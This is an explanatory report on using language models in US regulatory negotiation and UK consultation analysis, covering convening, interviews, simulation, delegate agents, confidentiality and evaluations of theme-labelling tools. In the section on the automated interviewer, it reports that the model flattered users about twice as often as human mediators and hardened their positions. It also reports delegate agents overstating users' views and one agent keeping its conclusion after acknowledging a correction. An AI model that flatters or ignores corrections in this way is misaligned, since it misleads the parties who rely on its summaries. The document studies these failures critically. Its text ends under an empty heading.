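# Using large language models to mediate regulatory negotiations between opposed stakeholders

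## How rules are negotiated and what a language model could do

In a regulatory negotiation, the people a government rule will affect bargain over its text before the government formally proposes it. These stakeholders include companies that must comply with the rule, unions whose members work under it, campaigners, and residents near a regulated plant. Stakeholders who join the talks are called parties. A neutral person usually runs the meetings, and the aim is a text that every party will accept, even if reluctantly.

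Researchers now propose giving parts of that neutral person's work to large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write and analyse text on instruction. A model might interview the parties, summarise what they say, or draft the text they would sign. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how well people already do the job. The United States has four decades of experience with negotiated rulemaking, a formal version of it.

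### From comment to negotiation

US federal agencies make most of their rules through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must address the significant comments before it issues the final text. In the 1970s Congress directed agencies to regulate traffic safety, pollution and workplace hazards, and the procedure became more burdensome. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (Pedersen, Lubbers and Popper, 2023) recounts that agencies had to justify their proposals in detail, commenters had to answer in the same detail, and a court would later judge the rule solely on the record of this exchange.

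This arrangement encourages commenters to exaggerate. They write to the agency, never to their opponents, so a trade association that admits it could live with a tighter limit gets nothing in return. Commenters also have reason to put every conceivable objection on file, because judges will read the file. When Congress endorsed negotiation in 1990, it found that the ordinary procedure may lead parties "to assume conflicting and antagonistic positions" and then to sue.

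*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that 26 percent of the rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued from 1987 to 1991 were challenged in court, as were 35 percent of its significant national rules under two major statutes from 1980 to 1991. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that the figure was 80 percent. The paper traced that number to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. Most rules were not litigated, so the problem that negotiation was meant to solve was smaller than its promoters believed.

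The lawyer Philip Harter made the case for negotiating rules in a 1982 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. He thought that for some rules, though not most, the main interest groups would all do better by working out the text face to face. He set six conditions for negotiation. The parties must be identifiable and not too numerous, and the issues must be reasonably well defined. There must be several issues, so that the parties can trade one for another. Everyone must stand to gain from having a rule, or at least face a law that requires one. Everyone must be willing to bargain, which rules out questions that threaten a party's existence. And no party may be able to get its preferred result without negotiating.

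### What makes a deal possible

A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the need behind the demand. Pedersen and colleagues give an example in which Congress had told the EPA to control emissions from chemical plants. Without negotiation, the agency would probably have ordered controls on specific pieces of equipment, and the two sides would have argued over positions, one asking for more devices and the other for fewer. In the negotiation, the industry persuaded the agency and the environmental groups that a programme for finding and repairing leaks at joints and seals could cut emissions further at lower cost. The environmental groups' interest was in cleaner air, not in the devices themselves.

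Harter's last condition concerns a party's best alternative to agreement, meaning the best outcome it can get if the talks fail. That may be a lawsuit, a friendlier government after the next election, or the rule the agency would write alone. Harter wanted an agency negotiator at the table partly to tell the other parties what that rule, the "default option," would be. The possible deals are the texts that every party prefers to its own best alternative, and sometimes there are none.

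Suppose that an agency intends to make a plant cut its emissions by 70 percent, and that each percentage point costs the plant $1 million. The plant's lawyers see an even chance of overturning the rule in court, which would leave no rule at all, and would charge $3 million to try. Without a deal, the plant expects to pay $38 million (half of 70, plus 3), so it won't agree to a cut above 38 percent. A campaign group that estimates the same odds expects a 35 percent cut without a deal and will sign for anything higher. Both sides would therefore accept a cut between 35 and 38 percent. A mediator then circulates a clear, fair-minded draft at 50 percent, halfway between the industry's opening offer of 30 and the agency's 70. The plant refuses it, because signing would cost $12 million more than it expects to pay if it sues. If its lawyers later raise their estimate of winning to 80 percent, the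 largest cut the plant would accept drops to 17 percent, and the two sides can't agree on any draft unless the campaigners also revise their estimate.

Better wording does nothing about this, but a mediator could still help by finding a second issue to trade, such as a later deadline, or by getting the two sides to compare their estimates of what a court would do.

### The procedure step by step

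Congress built Harter's scheme into the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the Act permanent in 1996. The Act lets agencies choose whether to negotiate a rule, unless another statute requires them to. *Negotiated Rulemaking* (Carey, 2021), a briefing for Congress, and *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) describe how the process works.

In the first stage, convening, the agency may hire a neutral convener to talk to the people the rule would affect and report on whether negotiation is feasible and who should take part. The head of the agency then has to consider whether there are a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether a balanced committee can form, negotiate in good faith and plausibly agree within a fixed time. The head also has to consider whether the agency has the staff and money, and whether it will base its proposal on the committee's consensus as far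 as the law allows.

The agency then chooses the committee. It publishes a notice that lists the interests at stake and the people it proposes to represent them, and anyone who feels left out has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone. The Act caps the committee at 25 members unless the agency head finds that it needs more, and at least one member must represent the agency and have authority to speak for it. Leaving out an affected group can lead to a lawsuit. The EPA negotiated its rule on cleaner-burning gasoline with the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and environmental groups. Coglianese found that an association of about 200 tank-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, later sued because the rule made its members liable for the quality of fuel they only carried.

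The committee then sets its ground rules, including what counts as agreement. Consensus under the Act means unanimity among the interests represented, which gives every member a veto. A committee may agree on another definition, and Carey gives two examples. In 1995, a committee on Medicare payments to hospices decided that it had consensus if every member "could live with" the agreement as a whole, even if they disliked parts of it. A committee on aircraft lavatories required "no more than two negative votes in each issue area".

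The committee then bargains in meetings that are generally open to the public and chaired by a facilitator. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS), which supplies mediators to agencies, describes the facilitator's job in its brochure *Negotiated Rulemaking* as splitting the committee into working groups, training members in joint problem-solving, keeping to the schedule, mediating disputes and managing final approval of the text. Facilitators also do less formal work. During talks on wood-stove emissions, Harter, who was facilitating, took the industry's lawyer aside and told him that the environmental representative was ready to give him everything he needed "if you would only shut up".

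If the committee agrees, it sends the agency a report with the text of a proposed rule, though some committees write only a term sheet covering the main issues. If it agrees on only some issues, it may report those, and individual members may attach their own views. The agency then publishes a proposal, which need not be the committee's version, and takes public comments as usual. In 1996 companies that service student loans tried to hold the Department of Education to an official's promise to abide by the consensus. Judge Richard Posner ruled the promise unenforceable, describing the Act as creating only "a consultative process" before notice and comment. Courts also give a negotiated rule no extra deference. The parties can make firmer commitments, as in the wood-stove case, where everyone except the EPA promised not to challenge the final rule if it matched the agreed text.

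Agencies have never used negotiated rulemaking much, and they now use it less. Coglianese counted 35 finished negotiated rules between 1983 and 1996, out of some 47,600 final rules, or 0.07 percent. Schuck and Kochevar, extending a count by Jeffrey Lubbers, put the number of new committees at about seven a year in the 1990s, three a year from 2000 to 2007, and 2.4 a year from then until early 2013. Over the same periods, the share of new committees required by statute rose from 37 to 68 and then to 85 percent. In its 2017 recommendation, *Negotiated Rulemaking and Other Options for Public Engagement*, ACUS noted a modest revival. FMCS lists student-debt relief and commercial heating and cooling equipment among the negotiations it facilitated in 2023, and college oversight in 2024. The debt talks took place online, with more than 16 negotiators and over a thousand people watching. The trend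 suggests that in 2025 and 2026 agencies use the procedure mainly where the law requires it, above all in higher education, where the Department of Education must negotiate many of its rules.

### Whether it works with human facilitators

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised Congress faster rules and fewer lawsuits. The evidence on speed came from a study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 for the agency's substantial rules in general. When Coglianese replaced the four rules with all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had finished, most of the time saving disappeared. The rest disappeared when he added three pending rules, treating them as though the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996.

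| EPA rules | Average days | Median days | Challenged in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional comparison group | 1,108 | 872 | 35% of significant rules |
| Twelve finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 | 6 of 12 |
| The twelve plus three pending | 1,129 | 1,104 | not applicable |

If anything, the time comparison makes negotiation look faster than it is. Coglianese measured from the agency's announcement that it would form a committee, which excluded the preparatory work. For the four rules in the earlier study, this made the process look four months shorter than it did in the agency's internal files.

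His most telling case on lawsuits is one that supporters had held up as a model, although the EPA ran the negotiation outside the Act. In 1991 the agency proposed that a power station near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70 percent, averaged over thirty days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90 percent, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the parties settled on 90 percent averaged over a full year, which gave the environmental groups their percentage and the station more flexibility in meeting it. Five irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity and had taken no part in the talks then went to court. They lost, but not until a year and a half after the rule came out.

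Harter objected to both the method and the measures of success. He pointed out that one slow rule in the sample, on leaking equipment, was delayed because Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act. More fundamentally, he argued that saving time and avoiding lawsuits were never the main purpose, and that negotiated rules were better informed, stricter and yet cheaper to carry out. Interviews by Laura Langbein and Kerwin with participants in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemaking gave him some support. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied, rated the scientific analysis more highly and learned more from one another. They also spent nearly twice as much money and effort, relative to their resources. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, judged negotiation superior on almost every measure they considered. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing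 the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that Harter had no credible evidence of better rules. He has argued elsewhere that satisfied participants may have benefited at the expense of people who weren't part of the negotiations.

Neither side has much data. With twelve negotiated rules, two fewer lawsuits would have lowered the rate of challenge to 33 percent, just under the comparison group. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, and if they had picked the contentious ones, an equal rate would count as a success. Coglianese concluded that the EPA had tended to pick narrower, second-tier rules, which makes the result worse for negotiation. The 2017 ACUS recommendation did not settle the matter, because it contains no new figures on time or litigation. It treats negotiation as one option among several and attributes part of its rarity to workshops and listening sessions, which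 give agencies much of the same information with less paperwork. The study that ACUS (2017) commissioned alongside the recommendation updated the count of committees.

A language model would have to improve on negotiated rulemaking. This procedure takes about as long as ordinary rulemaking, costs participants roughly twice as much and does not reliably keep rules out of court, but it leaves them better informed and more satisfied with the result.

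### Consultation, deliberation and negotiation

Writers on AI and public decisions often move between three activities as though a success in one were a success in all.

| | Who takes part | What they can lose by taking part | What the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who sends a response | Very little; they concede nothing | Nothing; the government decides |
| Deliberation | Citizens, often a sample of the public | Little beyond their time | Usually nothing |
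| Negotiation | Representatives of organised interests, and the agency | Money, legal claims, their members' trust | The parties, so far as they promise; the agency politically more than legally |

In consultation, people answer an official request for views. In deliberation, they weigh reasons together and may change their minds. Only negotiation involves giving something up in exchange for something else. Citizens who dislike their group's statement can ignore it, whereas a company that dislikes a draft rule can take it to court. Most of the evidence on language models comes from consultation and deliberation, so a finding that participants liked a model's text is weak evidence of whether parties to a negotiation would sign it.

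### The jobs proposed for a model

The proposals would give a language model three jobs. As a facilitator, it would ask the parties questions, check that they have understood one another and keep the exchange civil. As a summariser, it would condense thousands of comments, or weeks of talks, into a text that a negotiator can read in an evening. As a drafter, it would write a statement, a package of trades or the rule itself. The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, already writes statements for groups of citizens. Such summaries, statements and drafts are mediated text once they reach the parties or the officials who decide. People would still choose who takes part and make the agency's final decision.

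Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make the general argument for such systems, though for deliberation among citizens. Relying on human facilitators limits how many people can take part. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and deliberative polls, which bring a representative sample together with trained moderators, reach a few hundred people at most. Comment periods reach far more people but involve little exchange. A model can prompt people to reflect, group and summarise their contributions, and moderate their discussion. Each further participant costs only computing time, the price of which has fallen about tenfold a year for work of the same quality. Enríquez and colleagues concede that models' summaries tend to under-represent minority views and that models are prone to flattery. They would keep models separate from formal decisions, whereas drafting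 a regulation would bring a model much closer to those decisions.

The argument from scale applies more clearly to convening than to the later work of a committee of 25. The tank-truck companies and the irrigation districts sued over rules that others had negotiated without them. A convener who could interview hundreds of firms and public bodies, instead of a few dozen, might have found them in time. The argument from cost looks stronger, because negotiation takes many hours of reading, preparing and redrafting. The effect on speed is harder to judge. The equipment-leaks rule took 1,823 days, but part of that time was spent waiting for Congress, and faster drafting would not have shortened that wait.

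The benefit most specific to bargaining is that parties could speak candidly in private. In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes a text to all of them. The plant in the example above would be foolish to tell the campaigners that it could accept 38 percent, but it might tell a mediator who keeps the figure secret and uses it only to steer the draft. A human mediator holds these conversations one at a time, while a model could hold all of them in an afternoon and return to each party with every new draft. It is unclear whether parties would confide in a model. Their lawyers may trust it less than a person, especially if the agency pays for it and a court might order the release of its logs. ACUS already advises agencies to warn committee members that the documents they submit will generally become public.

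## Preparing the parties before they meet

Much of a mediator's work comes before the first joint session. Bellman and Podziba (2012), in *Public Policy Mediation*, call this stage the assessment. The mediator interviews the parties, draws up the agenda, learns what people have already tried, and checks whether anyone needed for a workable deal is missing. In US negotiated rulemaking, the convener does the assessment.

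The interviews also uncover the reasons for each party's opening demand. For example, a plant might offer to cut its emissions by 30 percent. When asked why it chose that figure, its managers may explain that they could cut more if they fitted the equipment during a shutdown planned for three years' time. The deadline then matters more to them than the percentage. If the campaigners care more about the percentage, the two sides can trade a later deadline for a deeper cut, an option nobody could have seen from the opening demands.

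Mediators often skip preparing the parties before the first session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent had no substantive communication with the parties before that session in civil cases, and 61 percent had none in family cases.

### An automated interview

Bergen and Kraus built a system that interviews one party at a time and reports to a human mediator. It has four modules, each a separate set of instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

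The prediction module reads the conversation so far and scores the person from 1 to 5 on eleven points, including the importance of each issue, frustration and trust in the mediator. The dialogue module uses those scores to decide what to ask next. It works through eight phases, which begin with building rapport, cover topics such as preferences, priorities and the other side's point of view, and end with a closing. It is told to ask one question at a time and not to offer solutions. It is also told not to mention in its introduction that it is an AI, though it must admit this if asked. A public agency should drop that instruction, because parties can't judge what to confide without knowing that they are talking to an AI.

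The critic module checks every reply before the person sees it. It rejects replies that run past three sentences, ask two questions or repeat an earlier one. It also flags a conversation that is about to end before every topic has been covered. The summary module then writes a one-page report for the mediator. The report ranks the person's preferences, separates fixed points from flexible ones, describes how the person expresses disagreement and suggests possible compromises.

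The test case was a quarrel between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student played one roommate and talked to either the system or a professional mediator for eight to ten minutes. Students rated their own preparation on five-point scales before and after the conversation. A second study repeated the test with the system instructed to flatter less and challenge more.

| | Model, first study | Human mediators | Model, second study |
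|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 | 3.00 → 3.41 (n.s.) |
| Confidence in a good outcome for all | 3.27 → 4.07 | 3.18 → 3.91 | 3.68 → 4.09 (n.s.) |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 (n.s.) | 2.91 → 3.82 | 3.68 → 4.41 |
| Messages that affirmed the user | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Change in importance of the issues | +0.20 | −0.36 | not reported |

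*n.s.: not statistically significant.*

The prediction module inferred participants' views more accurately than the mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 points against 0.95. This is the most promising result for regulatory work, where the mediator needs an accurate ranking more than a pleasant conversation. But in the first study the system agreed with people about twice as often as the mediators did. Its users came to treat the issues as slightly more important, while the mediators' clients came to treat them as less important. An interview that hardens positions is worse than no interview. The critic had rejected only 2.6 percent of messages because individual compliments looked harmless. With new instructions, it intervened in 22.2 percent, and the flattery fell to the human level. It is unknown whether the system also stopped hardening users' positions.

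Bergen and Kraus call the two kinds of preparation broadly comparable, and groups of 20 are too small to support a much stronger claim. Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, and neither group got better at seeing the other side's view. A student playing a roommate speaks only for herself, whereas a trade association's negotiator has a mandate, members who disagree with one another, and legal advice not to answer many questions.

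The studies also did not test whether mediators found the one-page reports accurate. The nearest evidence comes from *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), which found GPT-4's case summaries comparable to experts' summaries. It also warned that automated summaries may miss the emotional side of a negotiation.

### Rehearsing the negotiation

Once the parties have ranked their issues, models can simulate the bargaining before it begins. In *Risk negotiation* (2024), Ehling-Schulz, Filter and colleagues proposed a framework for negotiating "One Health" risks, which cut across human, animal and environmental health. Fetsch, Savvateev and colleagues turned part of it into software in *Tackling One Health Risks* (2025).

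Each party first writes a position paper. A model turns the papers into a list of issues with several options for each, and the parties edit the list. Each party then privately divides 100 points among the issues, scores the options and sets the minimum total it would accept. The software assigns each party's scores to a separate model agent, and the agents bargain for twelve rounds. After many runs, the parties receive the most popular deals and discuss them.

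One test was about whether farmers in Central Europe should keep using *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills insects but may also cause food poisoning. The farmer and the food safety authority accepted the agents' preferred deal, but the consumer refused it because it offered the public only regular updates about spraying. The three then disclosed their scores on that issue.

| | Full information and labels | Regular updates | Minimal information |
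|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Food safety authority | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Consumer | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 10 | 4 |

They switched to full information and labels, and everyone agreed. The change lowered the farmer's score by one point and the authority's by eight, and raised the consumer's by twenty. Anyone who could see all three parties' scores would have found this option by adding them up, but each agent had only its own party's scores.

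The second test, on hunting wild boar in Germany, went similarly. The animal protection representative rejected the agents' two preferred deals, then disclosed that two of the five issues carried 80 percent of its points. It accepted moderate hunting in exchange for a ban on hunting tourism and a priority for non-lethal methods. In both tests, the simulation gave the parties specific deals to reject, and they reached agreement through what they told each other afterwards.

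Members of the project team played all the parties, in two-hour online sessions in 2024. The tests therefore show that people can complete the procedure in the time allowed, but not that a farmers' union would score its options candidly or that its members would accept the result. *AI-powered risk negotiation mechanism to support the interaction among sectors* (Sepe, 2025) presents the tool for the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and lists only these two cases.

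Rehearsing alone is harder for a company because the model has to guess the opponents' scores. For *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) had three models predict which of 34 kinds of stakeholder would gain or lose under 153 AI policies, then compared the predictions with expert analyses. All three models scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when a separate agent played each stakeholder than when one prompt covered them all. Longer descriptions of the stakeholders' activities and interests lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45, and adding examples from earlier policies raised it to 0.72. A company would do better to give the model its opponents' record on past rules than a long description of them.

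When a simulated opponent accepts a pitch in rehearsal, the negotiator also learns almost nothing about how persuasive the pitch is. Le and colleagues took 121 proposals that simulated parties had accepted and replayed each decision. The agents took the proposed action 5.8 percent of the time with no proposal in front of them, 35.5 percent with a full persuasive pitch, and 40.5 percent when the action was merely listed as an option.

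Predictions of alliances were no more reliable. Simulated versions of NVIDIA and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, whereas the real companies had made separate commitments to a federal programme. In a scenario on semiconductor export controls, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 did. These results came from older models (GPT-3.5 and two from around 2024), and current ones may predict better.

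Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful to people who know the subject. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning at one institution, found that officials who saw a wrong simulation corrected it and, in doing so, voiced knowledge they had never spelled out. A union could use a rehearsal the same way, by asking its negotiators what the simulated employer got wrong.

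### Delegates for people who cannot attend

A small firm or a residents' group may have nobody to send to a negotiation. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent takes part in discussions for an absent user. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views, and uses them to write opinions on the topics it joins. It also ranks the joint statements the agents propose. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

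The agents' opinions were too much alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The agents probably repeated the model's default answer on the topic. In a rulemaking where agents represented fifty small refiners, an official could mistake this similarity for agreement among the refiners.

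Habermolt's users spoke only for themselves, in discussions with no binding outcome, and often didn't know which discussions their agents had joined. Organisations can't negotiate this way. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2022), a person who applies for a seat on a rulemaking committee must show authority to represent the parties concerned and promise in writing to participate actively and in good faith. A delegate would be better suited to the more modest job of reading each draft and alerting the absent group when a clause affects it. Such alerts might have been enough for the tank-truck companies that were left out of the gasoline negotiation.

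No one has shown that any of these systems can find such groups. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that a model could list the relevant stakeholders, but in both of their tests people chose the stakeholders.

### Who sees the interview notes

The notes may contain the worst deal a party would accept, and US law gives them some protection. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality* section bars a neutral in a federal dispute resolution proceeding from disclosing what a party says in confidence, with exceptions. Guidance from the Federal ADR Council, *Confidentiality in Federal Alternative Dispute Resolution Programs* (2000), explains that this protection covers the neutral's own notes but not anything a party shares with all the others. The parties can agree by contract to keep shared material confidential, but the contract binds only those who sign it and doesn't stop requests under the Freedom of Information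 Act. It is unclear whether the law protects transcripts on a software vendor's servers.

A convener's report is available to the public on request, so a model that prepares a negotiated rulemaking has to write a report on issues and participants that anyone may read and a separate, private file for the mediator. If it writes both from the same transcript, a person should check the report for anything that hints at a party's limits.

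The agency should have no access to the private file, because it is also a party. If its staff could read the file, they would learn that the plant will accept a 38 percent cut and would have no reason to offer 37. An independent mediator could operate the system under a contract that denies the agency access. Fetsch and colleagues suggest running an open model on local machines for confidential material, which also prevents the vendor from seeing it, though the parties must still trust whoever runs the machines.

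Bergen and Kraus keep each party's interview separate, so the system can't pass one party's secrets to another. They acknowledge that this also prevents it from spotting trades between the parties. Finding those trades requires combining the profiles, and if a single model does this, its proposals can reveal the parties' limits. For example, campaigners who keep pressing for a deeper cut and never see a draft above 38 percent will work out the plant's limit. Human mediators run the same risk, but a model can produce many more drafts in an afternoon, so the operator should cap the number of proposals each party can request.

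Efrain Martinez, a mediator with the US Justice Department, told Civil Rights Mediation that he asks each group what he may repeat, and to whom (*How did you deal with issues of confidentiality during your casework?*). A model could ask the same about every item in its notes and treat anything without a clear answer as secret.

### Catching a wrong profile

A mistake in a party's profile often surfaces late, when the party rejects a draft that it should have liked. The profile's format may be the cause. The consumer in the biopesticide test had scored regular updates at zero, but points from other issues can make up for a zero, so a points total can't represent a condition like "we won't sign without labels".

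Some mistakes are visible earlier, in the wording. When Habermolt's users corrected their agents, they often toned down claims, changing "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally". The agents' instructions forbade hedging, which probably contributed to the overstatement. In a negotiation, such overstatement turns a preference into a red line, and the mediator stops looking for trades on that issue. Other users added a point that the agent had left out. Stock phrases repeated across different parties' profiles are another warning sign.

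A profile can also go out of date. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people divided 100 points among the issues before and after role-playing a quarrel between a buyer and a seller. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order.

The remedy is a read-back, in which the party checks each line of the profile against the interview passages that support it, and confirms, changes or deletes the line before anyone uses the profile. Bergen and Kraus's system skips this step and sends its report straight to the mediator. The read-back should be required, because only 8 of the 91 people whose hosted agents had submitted opinions on Habermolt ever revised one. For an organisation, someone with authority over its negotiating mandate should sign off. The party should also be able to edit the text by hand, since one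 Habermolt agent acknowledged a correction but kept its original conclusion.

The party should repeat the read-back before each new draft. Low and colleagues suggest recording whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. Either way, the mediator has to recheck any draft that relied on the old version. Habermolt doesn't do this for past contributions. A read-back won't expose a party that deliberately misstates its limits, but offering a concrete choice will catch many honest errors. If the profile ranks the deadline above the percentage, the mediator can ask the plant whether it would rather cut 45 percent in five years or 35 percent in two. If the plant picks the second, the mediator should recheck the ranking.

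## Sorting and summarising consultation responses

Only the parties are interviewed, so everyone else who cares about a rule sends a written response. The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials or contractors read a sample, list the themes they find, and then go through every response to mark which themes it mentions. This can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to *Consult*, a project page from the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds software to replace most of this work.

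A mediator needs to use consultation responses to identify groups that nobody has invited to the negotiation and objections that a draft will have to withstand. The UK government has tested its software for analysing responses in detail, but mostly on whether it counts common themes the way people do.

### How Consult works

The Incubator's tool is called Consult. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and how it performed on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

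The work has two stages. In the first, theme generation, the software groups the answers to each question by topic, using every response instead of a sample. It produces a long list of themes, then condenses it into a shorter one. Officials who know the policy read both lists alongside example responses, and merge, split, rename or add themes until they are ready to sign off the list. In Scotland, for example, they split a theme covering all "protected characteristics" (age, disability, race and so on) into one for each. They found the job exhausting, partly because they couldn't change the list after signing it off and felt it had to be perfect.

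In theme mapping, a language model reads each response and assigns it one or more themes from the agreed list. A reviewer can open any response to see and change its assigned themes. A dashboard then shows how often each theme appeared.

### Measuring agreement

The evaluations compare the tool's labels with a reviewer's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found.

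Suppose the tool gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer gives it A, B and C. Both of the tool's labels are right, so precision is 1. The tool found two of the reviewer's three labels, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

Makinson and colleagues calculate this for each response with at least one assigned theme and take the average, so a long response with many themes counts no more than a short one.

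F1 treats every label as equally important. If a trade association makes ten points and the tool catches nine, the score is 0.95, whether the missing point is a complaint about paperwork or proof that the required equipment fails in cold weather. F1 also doesn't measure whether the tool captures what a response says about a theme. A tool could file the chemical industry's leak-repair proposal under "cost" and score a perfect 1, even though that label hides the idea that made that deal possible.

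### The Scottish test

The Scottish consultation drew about 2,000 responses, which six reviewers divided among themselves. The tool's average F1 was 0.76, and the reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60 percent of responses. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

The corrections were concentrated in a few themes. On one question, one theme accounted for 84 of the 148 removals and another for 70 of the 216 additions. These were the two most common themes, and the corrections reversed their order. The tool had counted 318 mentions of the first and 277 of the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. Makinson and colleagues judged the effect on the rankings negligible because themes generally moved by less than one place. But on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

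Both the tool and the reviewers could also label a response "Other", for a point that fitted none of the themes, or "No Reason Given". The tool used "Other" 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. Part of this gap does not reflect arguments the tool missed, because reviewers said they sometimes used "Other" for responses that were simply negative, or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. But they also used it for important new points, which the tool rarely identified as new.

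In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". The tool had marked these responses as giving no reason, but a person had found one. An official who saw only the theme counts would not have known about these reasons.

When the reviewers went back to these responses, they often felt that the original long list of themes had covered them. Many of the points were therefore lost when the software and the officials shortened the list. A longer list would preserve more of them but create more work for the officials who sign it off. Reading every response that the tool labels "No Reason Given" would also help, but it would find only about a third of the cases because the rest have ordinary-looking labels.

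The largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), removed the tool's "Other" option. 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Unlike the tool, reviewers could choose "None of the above", and they did so for 4.5 percent of responses, or about 3,200, in the main phase. The Incubator concluded, fairly, that the list had missed no common theme. Its ranking test also excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses, because they would have little effect on the overall picture. That makes sense for a summary of public opinion, but an objection serious enough to defeat a rule can easily appear in fewer than 5 percent of responses.

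### Reviewers who had already seen the answer

In all the Consult tests described here, the reviewers started with the tool's labels on the screen. In Scotland they spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. People tend to stick with an answer that is already in front of them, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer who would have chosen labels A and C unaided may accept the tool's A and B as close enough, and the evaluation then records perfect agreement.

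The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute, both ways. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 when people labelled the responses without seeing its output, and 0.93 when researchers corrected labels it had already assigned. Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different sets of responses.

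| Test | Reviewers saw the tool's labels first | F1, tool and people | F1, between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water regulation | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Transport, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 | not given |
| Transport, blind test | No | 0.75 | not given |

Anchoring also weakens the government's claim that Consult agrees with people more than people agree with one another. In the benefits test, the Incubator compared the labels of two reviewers who had both started from the tool's labels. Each reviewer's labels would usually stay closer to the tool's than to the other reviewer's, because the difference between the reviewers includes both sets of changes. Reviewers in the main phase left the labels unchanged for 73 percent of responses. If two reviewers each did that independently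 and never made the same change, they would match on only about 53 percent. The actual figure was 65 percent. So people would probably have scored lower than the tool in this design even if the tool were no better than they were.

The water figures are more encouraging. One group of reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged on 64 percent of responses and another did so on 69 percent, according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*, a page that collects its evaluations. At least one group matched the tool exactly on 83 percent, and the groups matched each other on 55 percent. Both groups therefore made the same correction on only about 5 percent of responses, so much of their disagreement with the tool probably reflects how subjective the task is.

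The blind transport test, which is the fairest comparison, also suggests that the tool assigns themes about as well as a person. On questions where several people had labelled the same responses, the tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. The department did not find that the tool was systematically less accurate for any demographic group it could check, although it had data for only three questions. In the benefits test, the tool's scores were almost identical for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

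The tool did worse at identifying themes. In the blind test, it found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75 percent, and only 57 percent on one question. Half of the themes it proposed matched none of the themes people had found. Some of these may have been real themes that people had missed, and others trivial or invented. The department therefore has officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes before the tool assigns labels. This takes between one and five hours per 100 responses.

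It would help if the software flagged uncertain labels. The department tried to identify these from the probabilities that the model gives its own outputs, but the probabilities were close to 1 for every label tested, including ones that reviewers rejected. The tool does put a confidence interval around each theme's frequency, but the interval accounts only for how the count might change with a different set of respondents, not for wrong labels.

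The same tool's scores can also vary widely. The benefits consultation attracted a separate campaign, and when two people reviewed those responses, the tool scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against them, while they scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per response, the tool scored 0.86. The Incubator does not explain the increase. A regulator using such a tool should therefore run a blind test on its own consultation rather than rely on a score from another.

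### The responses that officials still read

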